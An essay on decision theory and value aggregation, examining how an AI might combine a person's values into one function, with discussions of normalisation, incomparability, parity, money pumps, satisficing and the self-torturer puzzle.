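Armstrong had already worked on normalisation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and reported in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they had found no method clearly better than the others in every way. One candidate, min-max, sets the worst result an agent could bring about at 0 and the best at 1. Another, mean-max, instead sets the average result of acting at random at 0. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains the difference by what someone would pay for control. Under min-max, she is taking control from a nemesis who wants the opposite, and under mean-max, from a random process.

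The choice can matter a lot. Suppose preferences and pleasure both range from 0 to 100, but acting at random gives an average of 10 for preferences and 90 for pleasure. Min-max treats the two scales alike. Mean-max divides preferences by 90 and pleasure by 10, so a point of pleasure counts nine times as much as a point of preferences. A 5% weight on preferences under mean-max therefore equals only 0.6% under min-max, so a weight inside Armstrong's range under one method can be far outside it under the other.

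Armstrong found mean-max the most appealing, because it gives each value an equal chance to move the result away from what random action would produce. But in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he admitted that "random" was not well defined. Min-max did best on the formal tests. For instance, listing an option twice doesn't change its answer, but can change the average that mean-max relies on.

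People who use weights in practical decisions face the same problem. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends "swing weighting", which bases each criterion's weight on both its importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it. Someone choosing a job may care a lot about salary, but if all her offers are within £100 a year of each other, salary should have very little weight in her choice.

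### Adding values up or protecting the lowest

Armstrong's formula adds the two values together, but he doesn't think addition suits every pair. He is content to add reducing existential risk and reducing poverty, even if all his effort then goes to one of them. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would object to a life that lacked either one. For those he prefers a smooth minimum, a formula that gives the most influence to whichever value is least satisfied.

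*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) compares averages with minimums in a larger model. An AI has a budget of 1000 to spread over 1005 features of the world, with square-root returns. It knows that people care about five particular features and 100 of the others, but it doesn't know which 100. Some features are "stiff": they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level.

When the AI maximised the average of the features people cared about, it left the stiff ones barely above zero. Diminishing square-root returns kept them from falling to zero, but they also make a feature's best level proportional to its weight divided by its cost. A stiff feature therefore ends up at a fortieth of the level of an ordinary one that is equally likely to matter.

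When the AI maximised the expected minimum, it behaved more cautiously. With only a few stiff features, it mostly bet that people didn't care about any of them. With 40, the chance of that was only about 1.5%, so it had to protect them all. However, every feature's level fell as the number of stiff ones grew.

A strict minimum also removes most of the variety that Armstrong wanted to allow. In the 100-unit example, it ignores the weights and always selects an even split. Armstrong later argued in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that a weighted mixture that includes everything we know about the trade-offs will usually do at least as well as a strict minimum. If one essential feature is already below its safe level, an AI that maximises the minimum may give up almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of improving that feature.

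In the same post he said that getting the relative weight of a value somewhat wrong tends to have a small effect. It is much more dangerous to treat something essential, such as the existence of conscious minds, as one more good to trade away, or to leave a value out altogether. If an AI's goal includes only world economic output and human survival, no choice of weights between those two will make it protect human happiness.

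## What if neither of two good outcomes is better and they are not equal?

Armstrong doubted that any exact weighting of a person's values could be the true one. If he was right, one outcome may rank above another under some acceptable weights and below it under others, so that neither is better. Raz's example of a choice between law and the clarinet suggests that two such outcomes need not be equally good.

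### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Raz's chooser has thought hard about both careers and judges that neither would be better for her. The law firm then raises its offer by £500 a year, which makes the legal career slightly better than it was. If law and music had been equally good before the raise, law would now be better than music. Yet £500 a year doesn't seem enough to decide between them, and she still judges that neither is better, so they can't have been equal.

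Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its general form, in which A can stand for the legal career, A+ for the same career with the raise, and B for the musical one:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In Derek Parfit's version, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The first poet and the novelist seem evenly matched. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but that doesn't necessarily mean the second poet is better than the novelist.

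The argument doesn't depend on regret. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate even though she clearly prefers vanilla. So the lawyer missing the clarinet doesn't show that music was just as good. James Griffin warned against treating such losses as evidence that two things can't be ranked.

### Optimal and maximal outcomes

Suppose she cares about security and beauty and scores each outcome from 0 to 100 on both. She is sure that security should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but her values don't determine a more exact figure. Besides law and music, she could take a routine job, C, that offers a little of both.

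| Outcome | Security | Beauty | Total if security gets 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 80 | 40 | 56 | 60 | 64 |
| A+ (law, improved) | 82 | 41 | 57.4 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| B (music) | 40 | 80 | 64 | 60 | 56 |
| C (routine job) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

As with any family of value functions, one outcome is better than another only if no weight in the range ranks it lower. Law and music both beat the routine job at every weight. Music beats law at 40% and loses to it at 60%, so neither is better. Nor are they equally good, because they tie only at 50% and equality would require a tie at every weight. Improved law beats ordinary law at every weight but still loses to music at 40%, which matches the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A larger improvement would make law better than music at every weight if it raised both of law's scores by more than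 about 14%, for instance to 92 and 46.

If her options are A, B and C, then A and B are both maximal, because no option is better than either, but none of the three is optimal. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice only has to be maximal to be justified. He illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't rank them. Both haystacks were maximal, though neither was optimal, and starving was worse than either.

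So a person whose values don't rank every pair of outcomes can find several outcomes acceptable without having to accept all of them. If A+ becomes available, A also becomes unacceptable, and she is left with A+ and B.

The routine job offers more beauty than law and more security than music, so it lies on the trade-off frontier. Only the limits on the weights rule it out. If security could have anything from 20% to 80% of the weight, law would score 48 at one end of the range and music 48 at the other, so neither would beat the routine job at every weight. The routine job would then be maximal, even though it would score at least 10 points below the better of law and music at any particular weight. A person who finds that absurd can use a stricter standard and accept only outcomes that are best for at least one weight in her range.

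One bet may be clearly better than another even when she can't rank their prizes, as a problem from Caspar Hare suggests. Let B+ be an improved musical career that scores 41 and 82. The first bet gives her A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the second gives her B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the first bet's prize is not better than the second's. But Hare argued that she should take the first bet, because it guarantees her an improved version of one career or the other. The first bet averages 61.5 at every weight, and the second averages 60.

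### Incomparability

We can't tell from the table why her values don't settle on one weight. Raz took the small-improvement argument to show that the two careers are incomparable and that there is nothing further to find out. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for things that stand in no positive value relation. "Better than" is a positive relation because it describes how two things do compare, unlike "not better than". Chang also points out that two things can have a clear order without sharing a unit of value, so lacking one doesn't make them incomparable in either sense.

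Raz also argued that refusing to rank companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship at all. If a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave her spouse for a month, for example, she will probably be indignant. Raz didn't think companionship was worth more than money, because if it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. In his view, such a person has chosen a life in which that kind of companionship is not possible. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in, though that may be tolerable in an account of one person's values. The argument is plausible for marriages and friendships, but much less so for a choice between two jobs, since nobody has to refuse to compare law with music to be a good clarinettist.

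### Parity

Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that the careers can still be compared. In *The possibility of parity*, she argues for a fourth positive relation, "on a par", in addition to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

Chang's main argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it seems wrong to call them equally creative. Chang's argument uses an imagined series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is more creative than that last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang then claims that, between two very different things, a small change along one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If we apply this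 claim to each step back up the series, we find that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Since neither man is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative, they must be comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par.

The same steps work for the careers. If law gets worse by one point of security and half a point of beauty at a time, music becomes better when law falls from (71, 35.5) to (70, 35). On Raz's view, no positive relation holds between the two careers before that step, and music is better after it. Chang finds it implausible that such a small step could make this difference.

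Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is a vague expression, so Chang's argument may go wrong in the same way as the reasoning in the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Henrik Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, worries instead that anyone who says small differences never destroy comparability has already assumed that everything is comparable, because any difference can be broken up into small ones along single dimensions. Chang answers that she makes the claim only for certain cases, such as Mozart and Michelangelo.

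Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a definition of parity that doesn't need the chain. X is better than Y if a rational person must prefer X, and the two are on a par if she may prefer either one to the other. In the example, if every weight from 40% to 60% is reasonable, she may prefer either law or music, but she must prefer both to the routine job.

### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. On Broome's view, law and music are a similar borderline case. Each weight from 40% to 60% is one way of making "better for her" precise. Under each weight, law is better, music is better, or they are equal, but the result varies with the weight, so it is indeterminate which is true. The first and third steps of the small-improvement argument then wrongly treat what is indeterminate as false.

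Broome's argument uses a line of legal careers that improve in small steps, from one clearly worse than a career in music to one clearly better. Suppose some careers in the middle are definitely neither better nor worse than music. The edge of that middle zone is surely vague, so near its upper edge there should be a career X such that music is definitely not better than X, but it is indeterminate whether X is better than music. Under what Broome calls the collapsing principle, X is better in any such case, so it isn't indeterminate and the edge isn't vague. Since he thinks vagueness is undeniable, he rejects the idea of a zone of definitely incomparable careers.

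Several philosophers have produced counterexamples to the collapsing principle, which weakens the argument considerably. Chang also doubts that every career belongs to a line of this kind, because a small change can make a career worse as a whole or introduce a consideration that didn't matter before. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that it is economical. Everyone already believes in vagueness, and if it explains the hard cases, we don't need a fourth relation or a failure of comparison.

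Chang objects in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that a decree can settle a vague case but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no further question remains. If someone torn between investment banking and interior design stipulates that banking is the better career, she still doesn't know how the two compare. Chang calls this remaining question a "resolutional remainder". This is a good objection to the idea that hard choices are only about words, but it is less decisive against the view that the question stays open because the stakes are high and the decree was arbitrary. Whether someone is bald might feel just as open after a decree if a person's whole life depended on the answer.

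### Ignorance

It could also be that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, and she doesn't know which. This view is appealing for careers, since nobody knows at 22 how forty years in an orchestra would go. It also explains why £500 makes no difference, because the sum is tiny compared with everything she is unsure about. If the correct weight on security were 45%, law would score 58, improved law about 59.5 and music 62. Music would then be the best choice, and she would lose 4 points by taking the original legal job and never find out. Some philosophers also argue that the logic of comparative words requires one of any two things to be at least as good as the other.

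Ignorance is a less plausible explanation when the person has all the facts. Chang's example is someone tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what she could be missing. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes Chang's whole case for parity as proceeding by eliminating rival explanations such as ignorance, so the case needs examples like this one.

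What the chooser may do depends on which explanation is right. Raz thinks the person's reasons for each career are enough to justify choosing it. Chang disagrees when no positive relation holds between the options, because she thinks a rational choice requires some fact about how they compare. But she counts parity as such a fact, so she and Raz agree that the person may become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. If the comparison is vague, it may also be vague which choice is justified. One of the careers could be a plain mistake only if the explanation is that the person doesn't know how they compare.

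### Rawls on plans of life

John Rawls reached a similar view of whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He gave three principles for comparing plans. Under the first, we should achieve a given aim with the least effort and expense. Under the second, we should prefer a plan that achieves everything another does and more, so if we can do in Paris all that we wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, we should go to Paris. Under the third, we should prefer a plan that makes some of our aims more likely to succeed and none less likely.

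Rawls thought that these principles usually leave a class of maximal plans, none of which is better or worse than another. The rational plan for a particular person is the one in this class that she would choose after careful deliberation, with full knowledge of what it would be like to carry out each plan. To choose among them, she has to consult her own sense of how much she wants different things.

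His principles are quite weak on their own. They rank improved law above ordinary law because it is better on both values, but they can't rule out the routine job, which has more beauty than law and more security than music. To rule it out, she needs some view of how much security is worth compared with beauty, even one as rough as "between 40% and 60%".

Rawls also said that every maximal plan is better than every plan outside the maximal class. This is true when the options are law, music and the routine job, but not when improved law is added. Ordinary law then falls outside the class, yet music, which is still in it, is not better than ordinary law.

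### Picking and committing

Suppose someone deciding between two careers has deliberated as well as anyone could and still finds neither better. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed a shopper facing a shelf of identical soup tins. The shopper has a reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer any particular one, so she just takes one. They called this "picking" and reserved "choosing" for selection based on reasons.

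If any maximal outcome is acceptable, she may pick a career the way a shopper picks between identical soup tins, perhaps by tossing a coin. Many people would find this strange because law and music, unlike the tins, differ in almost everything she cares about, and she has strong reasons for both. Picking also gives her no reason to continue with the career, so if both offers were still open a month later, she could toss the coin again.

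Chang's account of commitment deals with the second difficulty. She distinguishes reasons that the facts give us from reasons that we create by an act of will. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to prefer it. If the same choice comes up again, this reason favours staying with that option. Commitment can't make just any outcome acceptable, because it creates reasons only when the given reasons don't settle the choice. The person choosing a career couldn't make the routine job as good a choice as music by committing to it. But if she can create a reason at will, it isn't obvious why she couldn't also cancel it at will, and then the reason would do little to keep her in her career.

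### The money-pump objection

Switching between options can leave her worse off even if she never swaps one for something worse. Suppose she has accepted improved law and can swap it for music. Music isn't worse, so she may swap. Later she can swap music for ordinary law, which isn't worse than music, so she may swap again. She now has ordinary law when she could have kept improved law. If she then pays a small fee to return to improved law, she will be back where she began with less money, and she can repeat the cycle.

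Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such cases to argue that a rational person always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. He admits that this simple version is weak, because she need not make the second swap, and a would-be exploiter may only have traded her one good career for another. He therefore builds a version in which caution leads to the loss.

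The following version of his case uses the same numbers. Let A− be a still worse legal career at (78, 39) and B− a slightly worse musical one at (39, 78). She holds A+ and knows that up to four offers will come, in the order A, A−, B, B−. Accepting any of them ends the series. If she refuses them all, she keeps A+. Gustafsson assumes that she reasons backwards from the end:

- At the fourth offer she could reasonably take B− or keep A+, since neither is better.
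- At the third offer, refusing B might therefore leave her with B−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than B. A cautious person accepts B.
- At the second offer the real choice is then between A− and B, and she could reasonably take either.
- At the first offer, refusing A might therefore leave her with A−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than A. So she accepts A.

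She has given up A+ for A, although she could have kept A+ by saying no four times. Someone who had settled on any one weight would have no gaps and would never do this.

### Refusing what is worse than something already turned down

In a discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Elliott Thornley proposes a solution that keeps the gaps, which he calls the Caprice Rule. A person following it considers whole sequences of choices instead of single swaps. She rules out any sequence if another available one would end in something better, and picks freely among the rest. As a result, she never settles for something worse than an option she turned down earlier.

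In the simple pump, someone who has given up A+ for B refuses to exchange B for A. In Gustafsson's version, she sees that refusing every exchange would leave her with A+, so she won't accept A or A−. She also won't accept B−, because she could have had B. She may therefore end up with either A+ or B. Thornley stresses that the rule never requires her to act against a preference. It only decides between options when she would otherwise have been free to choose either.

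Broome had earlier suggested something similar for Raz's example. A person who chooses law over music has also, in effect, chosen it over every worse musical career, and should turn those down if they come up later. But Broome allows her to change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier decision.

Gustafsson objects to this reply. Suppose two people have the same values and both now face a choice between B and A. One of them once turned down A+, and the other was never offered it. The Caprice Rule forbids only the first person from choosing A. Gustafsson thinks this can't be right, because A+ is no longer available to either of them and should now be irrelevant. He assumes throughout that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on the options still open, and he sees nothing irrational in abandoning an old plan if you don't prefer the result of keeping to it. If he is right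 about this, a person could follow the Caprice Rule, but rationality wouldn't require it.

Chang would object for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks part of the point of hard choices is that people may change direction, even at a loss. A clarinettist who turned down an excellent legal job at 25 may want to become a lawyer at 40, when she can get only a slightly worse one. If she were rationally required to follow the Caprice Rule, she might have to turn it down.

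She can perhaps answer that she isn't taking the worse option. If an outcome is a complete life, fifteen years of concerts followed by a legal career is a different outcome from a slightly worse legal career from the start, and it may be no worse than the life she turned down at 25. This answer is more convincing for careers than for contracts that someone swaps three times in one afternoon, because then only the contract she holds has changed.

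The rule also requires foresight, and John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that people usually don't know which offers will come later. Suppose she holds A and can swap it for B, and there is then an even chance that someone will offer her A+ for B. Thornley says she should treat the swap as a gamble. If she would accept A+, the swap gives her an even chance of A+ or B, with an average score of 60.7 when security gets 40% of the weight and 60.8 when it gets 60%. Keeping A scores 56 and 64 at those weights. Neither option is better at every weight, so she may keep A.

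Another participant thought that she should swap, because she would get either something better than A or something no worse. Thornley answered that this way of comparing gambles leads in a circle. For instance, take three gambles on a spinner with three equally likely results:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

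The first gamble gives a better prize than the second on result 1, and neither prize is better on the other two results. In the same way, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Yet all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

Critics also asked whether someone who follows the Caprice Rule still has gaps in her values. Once she has turned down A+ for B, she will refuse to exchange B for A, just as if she had always ranked music above ordinary law. Thornley accepts that her choices will gradually fill in the gaps, but he thinks this could take a very long time and might never finish. He also points out that she could swap A for B, swap back, and then refuse B+. Nobody with a complete ranking would refuse B+ if the first two swaps showed that she was indifferent between A and B. One critic replied that someone who ranked A first might have made the same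 swaps as a detour. A person's life may therefore look as if one exact set of weights had guided it from the beginning, even if her values would have permitted a very different life.

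## How good must an outcome be to count as satisfying someone's values?

An outcome is maximal if no available alternative is better, so a maximal outcome can still be miserable. An outcome is acceptable only if it meets some standard, and people who agree completely about someone's values can still disagree about that standard.

### Armstrong's tests for an adequate outcome

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, from 2018, Armstrong sketched how an AI might turn one person's contradictory values into a single value function. He thought earlier attempts had aimed for too much elegance. Hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, gives a complete answer by ignoring most of what people value. Other work goes deep into a tiny part of the problem, as in the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.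 Armstrong proposed to aim for an "adequate" result, which has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values.
- Any strong value she holds has a strong influence on the final value function, unless her other values point strongly the other way. This includes her "meta-values", which are values about her own values, such as a wish to care less about the short term.

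The second condition protects a value's place in the function but doesn't guarantee it a place in the outcome. With linear returns, an AI that maximises the function gives nothing to a value with 49% of the weight, even though that value strongly influences the function. Only the ban on disasters could then exclude this result.

Armstrong's 2019 test kept the ban on disasters and added that an outcome must be clearly better than the result of maximising a random value function. This addition is very weak, because a bleak future could still meet it. Maximising a random function would almost certainly direct all available resources to something the person doesn't care about, leaving her with nothing she values.

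The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a disaster, which Armstrong left undefined. He noted that if the final value function combines all of a person's preferences, it is hard to see what could show that the outcome it ranks highest is a disaster, because any preference against that outcome should already be in the function. His answer was that some judgements, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is secretly terrible, don't fit easily into the function, and that people can use a few of these as a separate check.

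Armstrong suggested to Wei Dai that every preference should get some positive traction in the future. This standard is more demanding, because a total can be high even when one value is lost. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he described his smooth minimum, which favours the least satisfied value, as a case of strongly diminishing returns to any one preference. But he added that ideally we would copy how the person herself trades off her preferences, rather than decide in advance how she should.

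### Applying different standards to the same four outcomes

Suppose again that an AI divides 100 units between a person's preferences and her pleasure, with square-root returns, and that the two matter equally to her. Her value function is then $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100-x}$, where $x$ is the number of units that go to preferences. The table shows how the AI would divide the units if it gave preferences a weight of 50%, 30%, 5% or 0%.

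| Units for preferences | Preferences, as a share of their maximum | Pleasure, as a share of its maximum | Total, as a share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 15.5 | 39% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.28 | 5% | 99.9% | 74% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 71% |

Armstrong regarded a weight of zero as a clear disaster and a weight of 5% as fine, but the totals for the two cases differ by less than four percentage points. Anyone who accepts the second case and rejects the first has to look at the two values separately and explain why it matters so much that preferences reach 5% of their maximum rather than zero.

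The next table applies several possible standards. It assumes that a random value function would leave both values with nothing, and that each gets 10 units in the person's present life. The right-hand column shows how many of the 101 divisions into whole units meet each standard.

| Standard | Which of the four divisions pass | Whole-unit divisions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Better in total than the result of a random value function | All | 101 |
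| Better in total than her present life | All | 101 |
| Neither value lower than in her present life | 50 and 15.5 | 81 |
| Each value at least 30% of its maximum | 50 and 15.5 | 83 |
| Each value at least 75% of its maximum | None | 0 |
| At least 70% of the best total | All | 101 |
| At least 75% of the best total | 50 and 15.5 | 99 |
| At least 95% of the best total | 50 | 59 |

Nothing about her values changes from row to row, so "she has many acceptable outcomes" means little unless the speaker also names the standard.

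How demanding a baseline is depends on the situation that sets it. Her present life scores 45% of the best total, and every division scores higher, even the one that ignores her preferences. The standard is much stricter if she must not lose any of what she already has, and it gets stricter the better her present life is. Someone who already had 50 units of each would have exactly one acceptable division.

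A floor for each value catches neglect that a total can hide. But no division raises both values above 71% of their maximum, so a floor of 75% would rule out every possible life. A floor can also conflict with the person's own values. According to *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, some people strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism, which judges a world by its sum of well-being, to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. These people don't want a guaranteed share for each of their other intuitions. Using floors also requires deciding which values deserve one. In Armstrong's example, someone who wants to eat bacon also wants to be slim, but may want to be slim only because she expects it to make her healthier or happier. If so, slimness doesn't deserve its own floor, though her health and happiness may.

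A test that requires some share of the best total always admits at least one outcome, provided there is a best. But the share depends on the zero point. If the worst division counts as zero, the four totals become 100%, 76%, 12% and 0%, and a 70% threshold admits only two of them instead of all four. There may also be no best outcome. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, mentions a genie who will grant any degree of well-being you name, with no upper limit. You could always have asked for more, so there is no best to take 70% of, although you could still name a life that is good enough.

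### Satisficing as a theory of choice

The economist Herbert Simon used the idea of satisficing to describe how people actually decide. People have limited reasoning ability, so they use rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote made the more radical claim that it can be rational to take something good enough even when you know you could have something better. His examples include a person who turns down a snack she would have enjoyed and someone who sells her house for less than the highest offer.

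Tucker doubts that most such cases involve satisficing in any interesting sense. To exclude mistakes and ignorance, he considers only cases where the person knows all her options and how they rank. She may still have a reason to choose less of some good than she could get. She might do so to keep a promise, to favour her family over strangers who need help more, to respect someone's rights, or to get another good that she can't weigh against the first. In each case she wants as much of the good as she can get, but accepts less for the sake of something else. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization", and most philosophers accept that it can be appropriate.

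A satisficer in Tucker's sense aims at a certain amount of the good, purely for its own sake, rather than as much as she can get, and she takes an option because it provides that amount. Someone with a habit of aiming at "good enough" may not qualify. As Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan pointed out in 1986, she might have developed the habit because it gets her the best results in the long run, in which case the best is still her ultimate aim.

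So Raz's chooser can accept either law or music without being a satisficer. She may want as much security and as much beauty as possible, but be unable to have the most of both.

A common objection to satisficing has two premises. The first is that if one option is better than another that is good enough, we have some reason to choose the better one. The second is that if we have such a reason, we may choose the other only when some opposing reason favours it. Together they imply that satisficing is never appropriate. Tucker thinks this objection and the other two leading ones fail. But he finds that nobody has yet given a good argument for satisficing either, since the usual arguments support only motivated submaximization, which is choosing the lesser option because an opposing reason favours it. He calls the result a kind of stalemate.

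The first premise is hard to reject if the value function already includes everything the person cares about, because "better" then means better by her own standards. If she replies that more makes no difference to her once she has enough, then her value function is flat above that point. The options there tie, so she is still choosing one of the best. Jitendranath suggests a similar reading in *Optimization and Beyond*, on which the satisficer is optimising with respect to being good enough.

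A satisficer who rejects that reading can say that an option's absolute merits are enough to justify choosing it. Jitendranath illustrates the contrast between absolute and relative merits with a joke about an economist who, when asked whether he is happy with his partner, replies "relative to what?" Alternatively, the satisficer can set a threshold on the scale of better and worse, but this raises what Jitendranath calls a familiar problem, that any particular threshold, such as 30% rather than 28%, seems arbitrary.

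### When something better is free

Some moral philosophers have also used satisficing to make consequentialism less demanding. A satisficing consequentialist requires people to produce results that reach a certain level, rather than the best results they can. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that such theories permit people to prevent good things from happening for no reason, as long as the outcome still reaches that level.

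Suppose the AI with 100 units destroys 51 of them and divides the other 49 evenly. The person's total is still 70% of the best, and each value is at about half of its maximum, so the outcome meets both the 70% share and the 30% floor. Yet the AI has destroyed about half of what it could have given her, and nobody has gained anything.

Bradley challenged satisficers to show that their theory solves a real problem, and to find a version that doesn't permit such waste. The natural reply is to excuse people from doing better only when it would burden them. Richard Chappell has suggested replacing Slote's minimum level of good results with a limit on how much of a burden morality can impose. Critics answer that versions based on effort would still permit murder in many cases. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) argues that both kinds of threshold are inadequate and proposes requiring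 a high enough ratio of good done to burden borne.

These replies suit duties to other people better than they suit a person's choice among her own possible lives. If an outcome is a complete life and her value function counts the effort and strain in it, then a life that ranks higher is better even with that burden included, and there is no further burden to excuse her from.

But Bradley's objection is about what someone may choose, whereas an acceptable outcome only has to be good enough by some standard. The person whose AI destroyed 51 units might have a good life, and that life could satisfy her values, even though the AI should have done better. Similarly, even if law and music would both satisfy Raz's chooser, it doesn't follow that she may take a worse legal career when a better one is available on the same terms. Chappell makes a related argument about moral theories in *Deontic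 Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*. He argues that the central insights of maximising and satisficing views don't conflict with each other or with those of a "scalar" view, which ranks acts as better or worse without requiring any of them.

### The self-torturer

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou offers a standard that doesn't need a numerical threshold. She distinguishes two kinds of appraisal. A relational appraisal compares one outcome with another, as when someone prefers one flat to another. A categorial appraisal puts an outcome in a class, such as "great", "good" or "poor".

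Her main example is a puzzle that Warren Quinn published in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. He receives $10,000 each time he goes up a setting, but he can never go back down. Each step adds too little current for him to feel the difference, so at every setting he prefers to go one step further. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would rather be at 0 with no money.

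No setting is even maximal for him, because his preferences form a cycle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. He can still say that some settings are good or even great, and that others are terrible.

These categories have vague boundaries. No single step takes him from a definitely good life to one that is definitely just okay, and if one did, he would presumably prefer not to take it. So if he only checks whether the next step would put him in a lower category, he will never find a reason to stop. Andreou therefore applies her requirement to the whole series of choices. Unless something unexpected happens, he shouldn't end up in a lower category than he could have reached, even if this means refusing a step he would prefer to take.

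This partly answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. The standard comes from the man's own appraisals, and it doesn't have to be exact. He may have dozens of great settings to stop at, with quite different amounts of money and discomfort. The number is vague, since no setting is definitely the last great one. Andreou's requirement also depends on what is available, because a merely good setting doesn't meet it if he could have stopped at a great one.

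### The uncovered-choice rule

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, accepts that the man should judge the whole series but doubts that he needs categories to do it. His preferences between all pairs of settings, including those that aren't neighbours, may already rule out the terrible end. Thoma uses a rule that Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 to study tournaments and majority voting. Option A *covers* option B if a person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything they prefer B to. The uncovered-choice rule forbids choosing an option that another available option covers.

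A device with only six settings, 0 to 5, is enough to show how the rule works. Suppose the man always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings because he can't feel the difference. When two settings are further apart, he can feel the difference, and he prefers whichever comes first in the order 2, 1, 3, 0, 4, 5.

| Setting | Settings he likes less than this one | A setting that covers it |
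|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | None |
| 3 | 0, 2, 5 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

He prefers setting 5 only to setting 4. Setting 0 covers setting 5, because he prefers 0 to both 5 and 4. The rule excludes 0, 4 and 5, which leaves three moderate settings. These still form a circle, since he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3, so whichever he chooses, he will prefer one of the others.

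Some preference-based rules are less strict. Thoma discusses one from Thomas Schwartz that permits any option in such a circle, as long as nothing outside the circle is at least as good as everything in it. Jitendranath also defends treating all the options in a top circle as equally good and picking any of them. All six settings belong to one circle, because he prefers 5 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 5, and setting 0 fits between 1 and 4. Both rules would therefore let him choose the torture.

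The uncovered-choice rule can also exclude outcomes that Andreou's categories would accept. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and a series of swaps leaves her with A minus a small fee. All four outcomes may be great. But A covers A minus the fee, since she prefers it and it does just as well against B and C, so under the rule she shouldn't have paid. Andreou would agree, but only by adding a principle against ending up with something that is worse than an available alternative in one respect and the same in all others.

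In these cases, then, Thoma's rule guides choice at least as well as the categories do. It is less useful for deciding whether an outcome satisfies someone's values, because it always leaves at least one option uncovered. If the man woke up with the device at 4 and could choose only between 4 and 5, the rule would select 5, where he is in agony. He would need something like Andreou's categories to say that neither setting is acceptable.

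Thoma doesn't regard either kind of appraisal as the final authority. When people choose between complicated options, they usually start from what they like and dislike about each one and form an overall preference near the end. They can make mistakes on the way. Someone might even prefer an option that is worse in one respect and better in none, and it would be strange to say that rationality required her to take it. People can also make mistakes when they sort options into categories. If someone who values music calls a life with less music "great" and an otherwise identical life with more music only "good", she has misjudged at least one of them by her own standards.

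## Can a person's own approval show that an outcome satisfies her values?

An outcome has to meet a person's own standards to satisfy her values, but she can misjudge whether it does. If we test the outcome by asking whether she approves of it, we have to say which version of her we are asking. She could judge it as she is now, as she would be if it came about, or as an idealised version of herself who knows all the relevant facts and reasons without mistakes. These three judgements may differ, because an outcome that fills forty years usually changes the person who lives through it.

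### When the judge changes with the outcome

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who has to choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other. With some invented ratings out of 10, the case looks like this:

| Who is judging | Philosopher's life | Fiddler's life |
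|---|---|---|
| Her later self in Oxford | 9 | 6 |
| Her later self in Sweden | 6 | 9 |

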